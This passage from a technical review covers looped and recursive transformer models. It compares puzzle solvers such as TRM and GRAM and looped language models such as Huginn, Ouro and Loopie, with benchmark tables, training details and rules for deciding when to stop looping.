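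The comparison is also unequal in computation. Over 16 steps, TRM does 84 times as much computation as the single pass, and the new model does 96 times as much. Shakhvalieva and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the single pass as a control for recurrence, not for the amount of computation.

Baek and colleagues ran a test closer to the missing control, using N-Queens, where the model has to add queens to a partly filled chessboard so that none attack each other. On 8×8 boards, a single-pass transformer with eight layers solved 40.4%, and one with 32 layers and 100 million parameters solved 40.2%, so adding distinct layers did not improve accuracy. A looped transformer with seven million parameters solved 68.1%. But the deeper network had no deep supervision, and many of these boards have several solutions, so the training answers conflict.

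VARC, the unlooped vision transformer that LoopViT was designed to improve on, scores 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2, slightly more than TRM's published score. The claim that single-pass models can't solve these tasks is therefore too strong.

### The same loop, trained differently

In Shakhvalieva and colleagues' setup, TRM and URM have the same number of layers and run the same number of loops, so the amount of recursion can't explain the differences in their accuracy. URM beats TRM by 48 points on the Game of Life and by almost nine on ARC-AGI-1, but loses by about ten on Sudoku. URM adds a small convolution that mixes neighbouring positions, and the paper also describes a different way of truncating backpropagation. A convolution suits the Game of Life, where only neighbours matter, though the new model does even better there without one.

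Training affects accuracy just as much. In the new model, each supervision step runs four cycles with two fast updates each. Shakhvalieva and colleagues kept this fixed on the arithmetic task and changed only how far backpropagation reaches. Accuracy on larger results ranged from 7.9% to 71.2% and was highest when backpropagation covered the last two cycles in full. Every version scored at least 89% on familiar results, so the difference would barely have shown up in the usual kind of test.

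Each setting had only one trained model, and the scores vary irregularly between settings. For example, going from three cycles to four, with one fast update in each cycle, raised the score from 8.8% to 65.5%. The exact optimum may therefore be due to chance, but the range of scores is still striking for networks that do identical computation at test time.

Even the way batches were processed affected accuracy. On the Game of Life, processing 8,192 examples at once gave 63.2% on the out-of-distribution tests. Processing them in four groups and adding up the gradients before each update gave 37.7%, although the two methods should be nearly equivalent.

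The new model also limits how far one update can move the state, lets a learned gate shrink each update further, and adds a little noise during training. Most of these measures made accuracy more consistent between runs without raising it much. On the Game of Life, the complete set raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 66.1% and cut the standard deviation between runs from 3.3 points to 0.1. On Sudoku, the average rose by about one point. Doubling the number of layers from four to eight brought no consistent gain.

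The model may reach its 66% on the Game of Life without simulating the game one generation at a time. In one training run that the researchers examined closely, accuracy was about 64% whether the target was within the range of game steps seen in training or ten steps beyond it, and the model gave its best answers after three to five supervision steps. A network that worked out each generation in turn would probably do worse on longer games.

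### Many runs and one answer

HRM and TRM are deterministic, so running them twice on the same grid gives the same answer. Two later methods add randomness and choose among several runs.

*Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (PTRM) adds noise to a trained TRM's state at every supervision step and uses the stop signal to pick an answer.

GRAM, from Baek and colleagues, builds the randomness into training. After each slow update, the network draws a random shift for its state, with the mean and spread set by a small output layer. During training, a second such layer receives the correct answer, and the first learns to match the second's output without receiving the answer. At test time, GRAM runs several times and submits the most common grid.

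*Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* makes it possible to separate the parts of the gain. On a validation set of pencil puzzles of five types, including Sudoku, the result of 100 runs depends almost entirely on how the program picks one:

| Way of choosing among 100 runs | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| At random | 80.0 |
| Most common answer | 86.2 |
| Highest stop-signal score | 94.6 |
| Perfect choice, if any run is right | 96.0 |

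Choosing one of the noisy runs at random leaves accuracy at 80.0%, so a single noisy run is no better than the deterministic one. The noise produces some correct answers that the deterministic run misses, and nearly all of the improvement comes from recognising them. On one puzzle that TRM failed, eight of 100 noisy runs found the solution and 92 stayed stuck on wrong answers, so a vote would have chosen a wrong answer.

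On a separate set of 49 pencil puzzles, a single-pass transformer solved 2.0%, TRM with its usual 16 steps solved 62.6%, and TRM with 1,600 steps solved 69.4%. Splitting the 1,600 steps into 100 runs of 16 raised this to 89.8%. By that measure, refinement accounts for roughly the first 60 points, and sampling then adds 27, whereas further refinement adds only about 7.

The sampling also depends on the refinement, because later loops turn noise in the state into a different complete answer. In the PTRM experiments, drawing random digits from TRM's output instead of disturbing its state produced almost no new solutions. Early noise helps more than late noise. With 25 runs on the validation puzzles, noise in the starting state alone gave 89.6%, noise at every step 91.8%, and noise only in the second half 85.6%. Much of the benefit thus comes from starting the same search in different places.

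GRAM's results on Sudoku-Extreme divide up in a similar way. Baek and colleagues averaged three training runs for each model:

| Model | Runs per puzzle | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Looped transformer without deep supervision | 1 | 61.7 |
| TRM | 1 | 83.6 |
| GRAM | 1 | 86.6 |
| TRM from random starting states | 20 | 91.2 |
| GRAM | 20 | 96.1 |

GRAM's three-point lead over TRM in a single run comes from training with randomness, but it is small compared with the variation between training runs. Running GRAM twenty times in parallel on each puzzle adds another 9.5 points. TRM reaches 92.1% when it uses about the same amount of computation for 320 sequential steps, so extra steps can recover much of that gain, but they take 2.8 seconds per puzzle, compared with 0.18 seconds for GRAM's parallel runs.

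GRAM learns a direction for its random shifts. Removing that direction lowers accuracy from 100% to 62.1% on 8×8 N-Queens but hardly matters on Sudoku, where shifts with no preferred direction reach 96.0%.

Neither selection method works on every benchmark. On Maze-Hard, at least one of PTRM's 100 runs matched the stored answer for 95.7% of mazes, but choosing a run by its stop signal scored only 84.5% and voting scored 87.0%, compared with 83.8% for a single run. On ARC-AGI-2, using 25 noisy runs for each altered copy left the two-attempt score unchanged at 9.7%. The vote across copies already supplies variety there, and the stop signal is a poor indicator of whether an ARC answer is correct. GRAM's 50.3% on ARC-AGI-1 uses one run per copy, so it doesn't depend on extra runs, though it does depend on the usual vote across 1,000 copies.

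### Tiny models and large ones

In 2025, TRM outscored most of the large language models that Jolicoeur-Martineau compared it with on ARC, but it no longer outscores the leading models. The scores below come from Baek and colleagues' comparison, except those for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which come from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*. TRM was scored on public tasks and the other models on hidden ones.

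| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8 | 1.3 |
| Claude 3.7 | 28.6 | 0.7 |
| o3-mini-high | 34.5 | 3.0 |
| TRM | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| Grok 4 | 66.7 | 16.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.0 | 31.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.5 | 72.1 |

Systems that run offline on modest hardware have scored even higher. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of that year's competition scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, up from 24.03% the year before. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the top entries, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Its agents use a compressed language model with 176 billion parameters to write and test a program for each task. The best small looped model described so far, LoopSight-Large, scores 16.0% on the public tasks.

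ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. HRM and TRM can't play them because they only turn one grid into another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in a setup that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and 62.7% in the foundation's standard setup, where the model keeps only the notes it writes. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% according to Raschka, possibly under different conditions. Faisal reports 100% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra with preserved reasoning. Astra reportedly loops its layers too, but these scores can't show how much looping helped, because other things also changed between models.

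Ranking tiny models against large ones mixes two kinds of test. A large language model gets a new task's examples in its prompt and answers with the same parameters it uses for every other task. HRM and TRM have to train on those examples first, so ARC Prize says their task-specific training "happens at test-time".

Training costs also complicate the argument from size. HRM's verified run cost $1.48 per ARC-AGI-1 task because the price included training. Claude Opus 4.8 on its low setting solved 88.0% of the hidden tasks at $0.67 per task, but that price excludes its enormous earlier training, which probably included many ARC-like puzzles.

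On a fixed family of puzzles, specialist models have been much more accurate than the general models tested so far. With 100 runs of 48 steps each, PTRM solved 91.2% of the 49 pencil puzzles at an estimated tenth of a cent each. The best single language model in that comparison, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 34.7% when answering directly, at $2.91 per attempt. PTRM was trained on almost 100,000 puzzles of the same types, and nobody outside the companies knows how many the language models were trained on. The comparison also predates GPT-6 Astra.

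Each of these specialists needs its own training, and it isn't clear that one small network could replace several of them. Shakhvalieva and colleagues trained a 27-million-parameter looped model on arithmetic, Sudoku, mazes and the Game of Life together. It solved 28.2% of the arithmetic problems, less than 0.1% of the Game of Life grids and none of the Sudoku puzzles. On mazes, it got 87.5% of the tokens right but completed no paths. The run stopped after 300 of its planned 2,000 epochs, so longer training might change the result, as might a better mix of puzzles.

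## Looped language models

A single language model has to handle many kinds of question, and it does so by predicting text one token at a time. In a looped language model, each token's hidden state goes through the recurrent core several times before the output layer computes a probability for every possible next token.

In a looped language model, the loops only refine the state from which the model chooses the next token. The model can't revise tokens it has already written, unlike a puzzle solver, which can revise the cells in its draft. The best-known models use state feedback. There is much less evidence that prediction feedback works in language models.

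### Huginn

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues introduced the model Huginn in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* in 2025. It has 3.5 billion parameters and was trained on 800 billion tokens of general text, code and scientific writing. Two input layers run once, a core of four layers repeats, and two output layers finish the prediction. With 32 loops, the model executes 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

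Huginn's state starts as random numbers, which is meant to make the core layers reach the same result from any starting point. On every loop, a step called input injection joins the state to the output of the input layers, and a learned matrix shrinks the double-length vector back to its normal width before the four core layers run.

Training runs each piece of text through a random number of loops. The average is about 32, with most draws lower and a few much higher. Only the last loop's prediction counts towards the loss, but since any loop may be the last, the core has to produce usable states early as well as late. Backpropagation covers at most the last eight loops, so memory use doesn't grow with the number drawn. The input layers still learn, because their output enters each of those loops.

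The table shows the finished model's percentage accuracy on four multiple-choice tests where guessing scores about 25%. SciQ mostly requires recalling science facts, and HellaSwag requires choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage. ARC-Challenge, which is unrelated to ARC-AGI, contains school science questions, and MMLU contains exam questions from many subjects.

| Loops | Layers executed | SciQ | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge | MMLU |
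| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 | 47.1 | 29.3 | 24.1 | 23.6 |
| 4 | 20 | 80.0 | 43.5 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| 8 | 36 | 92.1 | 58.54 | 35.2 | 25.3 |
| 16 | 68 | 93.9 | 64.67 | 37.7 | 31.3 |
| 32 | 132 | 93.5 | 65.21 | 38.2 | 31.4 |

Huginn nearly reaches its best score on SciQ after eight loops, but its MMLU score is still barely above chance at that point. The number of loops matters even more on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems that the model answers by writing out its reasoning. Huginn solves none of them with one loop and 34.8% with 32 loops, or 42.1% if the checker ignores formatting.

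Geiping and colleagues also trained an unlooped model with the same number of parameters on the first 180 billion tokens. At that point, Huginn with 32 loops scored 48.8% on HellaSwag and 9.0% on GSM8K, while the unlooped model scored 37.3% and 1.8%. The unlooped model does far less computation per token, so the comparison shows what looping adds to a fixed set of parameters, but not whether distinct layers would have used the same computation better.

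Later training improved the model's accuracy only when it ran the core repeatedly. Between 180 and 800 billion training tokens, accuracy on HellaSwag rose from 48.8% to 65.2% with 32 loops but stayed at 29% with one.

### Ouro

In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two models, called Ouro, on 7.7 trillion tokens, almost ten times as many as Huginn. The smaller model has 1.4 billion parameters in 24 layers, and the larger has 2.6 billion in 48. Both loop the whole stack four times, for 96 and 192 layer executions respectively. Neither has separate input layers or uses input injection.

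Zhu and colleagues began training with eight loops, but the loss kept spiking. They suspected that so many loops amplified small disturbances in the gradient, and cut the number to four after three trillion tokens. At the same point, they made the larger model by duplicating the 24 layers already trained.

Unlike Huginn, Ouro makes a prediction after every loop, and all four count:

```
loss = p_1·loss_1 + p_2·loss_2 + p_3·loss_3 + p_4·loss_4 - β·H(p)
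```

Here `loss_t` measures how badly loop `t` predicts the next token. The weights `p_t` add up to 1 and come from a small exit gate, which can also stop the loop early. Without the last term, training tends to put all the weight on loop four. Later loops usually predict better, so the gate gives them more weight, and they then receive more of the training signal and improve further. `H(p)` is largest when the weights are equal, so subtracting it lowers the total loss when the gate keeps some weight on the early loops.

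Training a looped model to predict well after early loops can lower its accuracy after the last one. Le and colleagues describe a version of Google's Gemma that runs its layers twice. Raising the weight of the first loop's loss from 0.01 to 0.05 improved average accuracy from 42.1% to 46.0% after the first loop and from 52.4% to 52.6% after the second. At a weight of 0.30, accuracy rose to 48.5% after the first loop but fell to 52.2% after the second.

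The next table gives results for the smaller Ouro model. The last column shows how its "Thinking" version, which was further trained to write out long solutions, did on a set of olympiad problems.

| Loops | Layers executed | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge | MMLU | OlympiadBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 24 | 55.2 | 37.6 | 41.2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 48 | 71.2 | 54.9 | 60.4 | 59.7 |
| 3 | 72 | 74.1 | 59.5 | 66.7 | 70.7 |
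| 4 | 96 | 74.3 | 60.9 | 67.5 | 71.6 |

Most of the gain comes from the second loop, and running more than the four loops used in training generally lowers accuracy. Stopping after one loop hurts accuracy most on the olympiad problems, probably because errors accumulate over a long written solution.

On HellaSwag, both Huginn and Ouro gain little after about 70 executed layers, but Huginn takes 16 loops to reach that depth and Ouro takes three. Two models aren't enough to establish a rule, but they show that a loop count means little unless the number of layers in the core is also known.

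Zhu and colleagues compared Ouro with unlooped models of up to 12 billion parameters. BBH is a mixed set of hard reasoning tasks, MATH500 contains competition maths problems, and HumanEval tests programming.

| Test | Ouro 1.4B | Qwen3 4B | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 67.4 | 73.2 | 74.6 | 76.6 | 72.1 |
| HellaSwag | 74.3 | 75.7 | 79.7 | 79.6 | 83.7 |
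| BBH | 71.0 | 71.0 | 80.5 | 77.7 | 78.4 |
| GSM8K | 78.9 | 72.9 | 81.6 | 83.1 | 77.2 |
| MATH500 | 82.4 | 59.6 | 90.9 | 62.3 | 83.2 |
| HumanEval | 74.4 | 77.4 | 78.7 | 84.8 | 46.3 |

Ouro performs comparably to models two to three times its size, which helps when memory is limited. It saves less computation than its parameter count suggests, since it uses each parameter four times per token. Oddly, the larger Ouro leads Qwen3 8B by almost 29 points on MATH500 but trails it on GSM8K. This discrepancy probably has more to do with training data or answer format than with depth. Ouro's last training stage included many worked solutions, and the unlooped models were trained on different data.

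### Storing facts and combining them

Ouro's scores don't show whether looping lets a network hold more facts or use the facts it holds better. Zhu and colleagues tested these two possibilities separately, using small models and artificial data.

To measure storage, researchers generated biographies of up to 500,000 invented people, each with a random gender, birth date, university, major and employer. A network can't infer these random facts from one another, so the number it predicts correctly measures how much information it has memorised. Networks with 1 million to 40 million parameters all stored about two bits per parameter whether they ran once or four times, so looping did not increase storage.

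To measure how well networks use facts, they trained them on arithmetic modulo 23 written in prefix form. For example, `+ * 6 5 4` means 6 × 5 + 4 = 34, so the answer is 11. The network has to know the arithmetic facts and work out the nested expression without writing any intermediate results. The table gives accuracy on the longest expressions in each version of the task.

| Layers and loops | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
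| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 layers, once | 21.5 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| 2 layers × 6 | 98.1 | 96.3 | 78.0 |
| 3 layers, once | 75.4 | 29.8 | 11.0 |
| 3 layers × 4 | 97.9 | 95.8 | 92.2 |
| 6 layers, once | 84.7 | 59.5 | 20.0 |
| 6 layers × 2 | 93.4 | 88.5 | 35.1 |
| 12 distinct layers, once | 93.6 | 94.4 | 34.8 |

Every looped network executes 12 layers, counting repeats. A network that runs three layers four times beat one with 12 distinct layers by 57 points on the longest expressions, with a quarter of the layer parameters. All the networks had the same training budget, so the one with 12 distinct layers might catch up with more training. Zhu and colleagues suggest that it learns more slowly because it has to learn the same procedure at several depths.

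Looped networks also needed fewer training examples to answer questions that chain three facts about invented people. This fits Kohli and colleagues' finding that a looped core can use any stored fact at any step of a chain.

The same trade-off appears in ordinary text. Le and colleagues cite a comparison from Saunshi and colleagues' experiments with 250 billion tokens, in which a 12-layer block run twice averaged 34.3% on maths word problems and 24 distinct layers averaged 29.3%. But the looped model was worse at predicting text, with a perplexity of 7.90 compared with 7.40 (lower is better). Predicting text depends heavily on remembered facts and phrases, and the looped model had half as many layers to store them in.

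### Which layers to loop

Huginn repeats a small core of middle layers, while Ouro repeats all its layers. *Towards Looped Models Done Right* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two designs under equal conditions. Each looped model had 730 million parameters in 28 layers, executed 112 layers counting repeats, and was trained on 336 billion tokens. The full-stack version ran all 28 layers four times. The middle version had eight input layers, a 12-layer core run eight times, and eight output layers. Two unlooped models, with 28 and 112 distinct layers, serve as reference points. TriviaQA tests factual recall and MBPP+ tests programming.

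| Test | 28 layers, once | Full stack looped | Middle looped | Middle looped, with input injection | 112 distinct layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 25.2 | 28.5 | 28.6 | 29.4 | 38.8 |
| MMLU | 39.9 | 46.3 | 47.3 | 49.8 | 54.9 |
| BBH | 34.4 | 45.8 | 48.3 | 54.9 | 55.9 |
| MBPP+ | 35.2 | 41.0 | 43.1 | 47.4 | 51.1 |
| GSM8K | 29.1 | 55.0 | 62.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 |
| MATH500 | 12.8 | 20.8 | 32.8 | 29.2 | 47.6 |

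Looping only the middle layers raised the MATH500 score by 12 points and the GSM8K score by seven, compared with looping the full stack. A likely reason is that the middle layers no longer have to read tokens and predict the next one on every pass, because the outer layers do that once.

The unlooped models can also be used to check the storage experiment at a more realistic size. Looping the middle layers closes 94% of the gap between models with 28 and 112 distinct layers on GSM8K, but only a quarter of it on TriviaQA.

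Input injection helps most where the answer depends on details in the prompt, such as worked examples or the specification of a program. On the two maths tests, it lowered the score by about three points. Huang and colleagues suggest that repeating the input may pull the state back towards the question instead of letting it move on to intermediate results. They have not yet repeated these runs with other random seeds. MATH500 has 500 problems, so a difference of three or four points is 15 to 20 problems.

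Two other features of earlier designs brought no consistent benefit. Starting from random numbers instead of the input layers' output improved some scores and lowered others. Adding a fast and a slow state that share one core, as in the Tiny Recursive Model, lowered the MATH500 score by seven points. This hierarchy of states therefore seems no more useful for language than it was for puzzles.

*How to Loop Your Transformer* (Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) also favours looping the middle layers when training computation is limited. The study tested seven designs with up to a billion parameters. For a given number of parameters and loops, looping the full stack generally gave the best text prediction, but it executes more layers per loop. In a 12-layer model with four loops, the full-stack design executes 48 layers in total, while the middle design repeats only the central four layers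 and executes 24.

In the same experiments, adding the current token's input vector again on every loop improved full-stack looping, which is further evidence for input injection.

Ekbote and colleagues also gave each loop a small correction to the shared parameters. This helped only marginally with two loops but clearly with four or eight. The corrections added 1.1% to 4.3% more parameters to a 300-million-parameter model. Using exactly the same parameters in every loop evidently hurts performance when there are many loops.

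Mixture-of-experts models can get a similar effect without corrections. Their layers contain many alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, and activate only a few for each token. Huang and colleagues found that a looped version with eight billion parameters used different experts on different loops. When they forced every loop to reuse the first loop's experts, accuracy fell on all six of their tests.

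### Loopie and the order of layers

The largest open looped models covered here are also mixtures of experts. *Loop the Loopies!* introduces Loopie-20B, which uses two billion of its 20 billion parameters for each token, and Loopie-6B, which uses 0.6 billion of its six billion. Both use two loops, running each layer twice before moving on to the next (A, A, B, B) instead of running the whole stack and then repeating it.

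In Loopie-6B, repeating each layer was slightly worse than looping the whole stack at first, but overtook it after about 1.2 trillion training tokens. The researchers think a layer can serve two adjacent steps more easily than two steps at very different depths. Ekbote and colleagues found the layer-by-layer order competitive only in their smaller models and with few loops, but their longest runs used 155 billion tokens, too few to show a crossover that late. Their models also had no experts. Loopie is the only evidence from a training run that long, so the best order at that length is still uncertain.

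Loopie uses two loops because the benefit shrank quickly after that. Its developers compared models that ran each layer two, three or more times with models that had that many times as many layers, and looping did best relative to the deeper model at two loops. They pretrained the models on 3.5 trillion tokens, then trained them on another two trillion tokens of instructions and worked solutions, followed by reinforcement learning on maths and code.

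| Test | Loopie-20B | Qwen3-30B Thinking | GPT-OSS-20B | Loopie-6B | Ouro 2.6B Thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 92.1 | 90.1 | 88.3 | 80.4 | 62.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 83.8 | 83.8 | 87.5 | 70.8 | 51.7 |
| MMLU | 81.3 | 85.8 | 81.6 | 78.4 | 82.7 |
| HumanEval | 89.0 | 97.0 | 92.1 | 84.2 | 95.1 |

Loopie-20B is about level with unlooped models of similar size on the AIME maths competition and behind them on programming. Loopie-6B beats Ouro by a wide margin on AIME but scores lower on knowledge and code. Ouro runs 2.6 billion parameters four times per token, while Loopie-6B runs about 0.6 billion twice, so its AIME lead can't come from more looping. Loopie's extra training on maths is a more likely explanation.

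### Converting an existing model

Training a looped model from scratch makes no use of the work that has gone into ordinary ones. In *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025) instead converted three existing models, each with about a billion parameters, into looped models. From TinyLlama's 22 layers, they kept layers 1 to 4 as input layers, 11 to 18 as the core and 19 to 22 as output layers. They discarded layers 5 to 10, which left about 700 million parameters, not counting the token vectors.

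Like Huginn, the converted model starts from a random state and receives the input on every loop. The average number of loops rises gradually during training, which saves computation while the core is still adapting. In a test with Llama, McLeish and colleagues estimated that a randomly initialised model would need at least 950 billion tokens to catch up with one built from existing layers.

Removing layers damages the model's general language ability, so the researchers added a "healing" phase of 26 billion tokens of ordinary educational text, followed by another 26 billion that mixed such text with instructions and maths. The table compares the resulting model with the original TinyLlama after the same further training.

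| Model | Loops in test | ARC-Challenge | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Converted, no healing | 32 | 32.7 | 39.4 | 52.0 | 14.5 |
| Converted, with healing | 1 | 31.6 | 36.2 | 26.5 | 9.7 |
| Converted, with healing | 32 | 37.7 | 44.8 | 51.2 | 14.2 |
| Original, same two phases | none | 36.5 | 44.4 | 45.2 | 12.8 |

Healing restored the general scores with little loss in maths. The converted model then beat its parent by six points on GSM8K and by much less elsewhere. It ran 32 loops to get these results, although it had trained with an average of only four. This meant executing 4 + 8 × 32 + 4 = 264 layers, compared with the parent's 22.

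A trained transformer can be converted into a looped model because of its residual connections. Each layer adds its result to the vector it received, so all the layers work on roughly the same kind of vector, and a block can accept its own output as input. In principle, one could loop the middle layers of a trained model without further training, and *Loop the Loopies!* mentions "Chain-of-Layers" methods that skip or repeat layers at test time. But the original training did not prepare those layers for a second pass, so any improvement depends on whether they happen to do something useful to a state they have already processed.

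### Returning a predicted value to the next loop

Huginn, Ouro and Loopie all pass a hidden state from one loop to the next. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (Grau García, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues, 2026) introduces a model that also passes on a prediction. The method, LLoCoT, replaces written reasoning with 64 vectors that the model refines together before it starts writing its answer.

The vectors need a target. A separate network compresses each written chain of thought in the training data into 64 vectors, and a second learned transformation adapts them to the language model. Neither is needed after training. The looped part is Qwen3-1.7B, an existing language model with 28 layers, and the loop runs all of them:

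```
s_r           = T(h_{r-1}, prompt)
mean_r, std_r = head(s_r)
h_r           = s_r + P(mean_r)
```

`T` is the whole transformer. The small output layer `head` predicts an average and a spread for every number in the 64 target vectors. `P` converts the predicted averages to the width of the hidden state, and the model adds them to the state before the next loop. After the last loop, the model samples the 64 vectors from the predicted distribution and uses them to write its answer. The main version has two loops, so it feeds a prediction back once.

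This is a soft prediction of a compressed version of the reasoning, not of the answer, and nobody can read it as a draft.

Grau García and colleagues tested the feedback by changing one part of the two-loop model at a time. Without feedback, the model scored an average of 63.1% over four closely related programming tests. Adding a loss on the first loop's prediction did not improve this score. Adding that loss and feeding back the prediction's average gave 63.6%. Feeding back a random draw from the prediction instead, with the same loss, gave 62.4%.

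A gain of half a point is very small. The margins of error on the individual tests range from about 0.6 to 1.1 points, and they cover only randomness in generating answers, not variation between training runs. Most of the gain comes from one of the four tests. No run combined feedback with the original loss, so feedback may work only with the extra loss. The comparison between the average and the random draw is cleaner because only the fed-back value differs. It suggests that noise in a fed-back prediction does harm.

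Feeding the prediction back can add little in this design. The model computes the prediction, `mean_r`, from `s_r`, which the next loop receives anyway, so the prediction contains no new information. At most, it puts some of the state into a more convenient form. In Carreira and colleagues' pose network, by contrast, each pass received only the drawn pose from the previous one.

These tests also leave little room for reasoning to help. The same model scored 63.2% when fine-tuned to write its reasoning first and 62.7% when fine-tuned to answer directly. The written reasoning took only about 80 tokens per problem. Without feedback, LLoCoT scored 62.9% with one loop, 63.2% with three and 61.7% with eight, so adding loops hardly mattered either. LLoCoT does show that two parallel passes can replace those 80 tokens without losing accuracy. Testing whether prediction feedback helps a language model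 requires problems where written reasoning makes a large difference.

### Reinforcement learning across loops

Most reasoning models go through reinforcement learning after pretraining. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the tokens in the better solutions more probable. A model like Ouro produces a separate set of token probabilities after every loop, so researchers must decide which of these sets the reward should change.

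Zhu and colleagues tried two approaches, and neither improved the model. They first generated text with all four loops but trained on the loop where the exit gate would have stopped, so the training didn't match the way the model had written the text. They then used four loops throughout. Training went smoothly but still brought no improvement, perhaps because small models have little left to gain after so much fine-tuning.

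Williams and colleagues (2026) introduced RLTT, a method that applies the reward to the predictions of every loop. Le and colleagues report that RLTT raised the larger Ouro Thinking model's accuracy on MATH-500 to 86.0%, compared with 71.6% for GRPO on the final loop alone. Rewarding every loop gives the early loops direct feedback on which tokens led to a correct answer, without requiring examples of correct intermediate steps.

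That comparison limited each solution to 2,048 tokens, which is short for a model that has learned to write long ones. In *Loop the Loopies!*, the same Ouro model scored 92.2% on MATH-500 without any of this training, presumably with a higher token limit. Part of RLTT's 14-point lead may therefore come from finishing more solutions within the limit. A comparison at a higher limit would show how much of the lead comes from better reasoning.

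## Deciding when to stop looping

One loop count rarely suits every input. In the smaller Ouro model, the fourth loop takes a quarter of the computation but adds less than a point on MMLU. The waste can be larger on ordinary text. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (Pagadala, 2026) cites Olszowiec and colleagues (2026), who found that in most of the eight looped models they examined, the first loop already produced the final choice for the large majority of tokens. A fixed count that is too low can produce wrong answers. The toy search for a route from A to F needs five loops, and with a limit of three it would answer "no".

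A halting rule is meant to match the number of loops to the input without using the correct answer. HRM's stop signal is one such rule, though HRM uses it only to save training time. Most other halting rules run during inference.

### Putting a price on time

Alex Graves's Adaptive Computation Time (2016) added a small output layer to a recurrent network. After every update, this layer produces a number between 0 and 1, and the network stops once the running total is close to 1. Its answer comes from a weighted average of the states up to that point. Without a penalty, the network would tend to use every update it could, so training adds a "ponder cost" that grows with the number of updates. A person has to choose the weight on this penalty, which determines how much accuracy the network gives up for each update it saves.

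PonderNet (Banino and colleagues, 2021) learns a probability of stopping at each step. During training, it scores the prediction from every step and weights each score by the probability of stopping there. It replaces the ponder cost with a penalty on stopping probabilities that differ from a geometric distribution, in which each step's probability is a constant fraction of the previous step's. At test time, it draws the stopping step at random from the learned probabilities.

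### Ouro's exit gate

Ouro's gate belongs to the same family, but it stops at a threshold instead of drawing at random. After loop `t`, the gate outputs `g_t`, the probability of stopping there if the model hasn't stopped already. With four loops, the rule is:

```
p_1 = g_1
p_t = g_t · (1 - g_1) · ... · (1 - g_{t-1})      for t = 2, 3
p_4 = 1 - p_1 - p_2 - p_3
stop at the first loop m where p_1 + ... + p_m ≥ q
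```

Here `p_t` is the overall probability of stopping at loop `t`, and `q` is the threshold. Suppose the exit probabilities are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2:

| Loop | Gate output | Exit probability | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 4 | not needed | 0.2 | 1.0 |

With a threshold of 0.7, the model stops at loop three, where the total first passes 0.7. A threshold of 0.5 would stop it at loop two, and 0.9 would make it run all four. Whoever runs the model can change the threshold without retraining.

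The exit probabilities also weight each loop's error in training, and Ouro's entropy term keeps those probabilities from concentrating on the fourth loop. Zhu and colleagues show that this term is equivalent to PonderNet's penalty with equal probabilities as the target instead of a geometric distribution. They wanted the input's difficulty to determine the number of loops, without a built-in preference for stopping early.

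A second training stage, after pretraining, freezes the language model and trains only the gate. Each token's target probability of continuing depends on how much an extra loop lowers the prediction error. An improvement of 0.05 gives a target of about 0.90, but no improvement still gives a target of 0.44, so the gate is never trained to stop with certainty. This stage raised accuracy on MMLU to about 66% with an average of 2.5 loops, compared with 64% before.

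These loop counts describe which loop's output the gate selects. In Ouro's released code, the model runs all four loops for every token before the gate picks the loop whose state becomes the prediction. Le and colleagues cite Vendrell and colleagues (2026) for this, and Pagadala confirms it from the code. Lowering the threshold can therefore change the text, but it saves no computation unless someone rewrites the code to stop early.

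### Stopping when nothing changes

Some stopping rules need no trained gate. Huginn can compare its next-token probabilities after successive loops and stop when the KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, falls below 0.0005. Other rules compare successive hidden states, or stop when the most probable answer is sufficiently more probable than the next. In Zhu and colleagues' MMLU test, a rule based on the hidden state scored within one or two points of the trained gate at an average of two to three loops.

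In the toy search, stopping the loop when the answer stays the same would end it far too early, at the first repeated "no", while stopping when the marks stay the same would let the search finish.

That guarantee doesn't hold for a trained network, even for its state. Kolokolov (2026), in *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers*, trained small language models that always ran each layer twice, then ran them for more loops. The direction of the hidden state settled steadily, so a rule that checked only the direction would have counted this as convergence, but the state's length grew and the predictions got worse. By six loops the loss had risen by between half a nat and a full nat (the unit of prediction loss), while looping had originally gained only 0.03 nats over an unlooped model.

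### A separate depth for each token

Mixture-of-Recursions (Bae and colleagues, 2025) trains a router to decide how many loops each token gets. Le and colleagues describe two types of routing. Token-choice routing assigns every token a number of loops in advance. Expert-choice routing scores the tokens before each further loop, and only the highest-scoring ones continue. Ranking tokens this way requires the whole text, which is available in training but not during generation, so when generating, the router predicts from the text so far whether the current token would have been selected.

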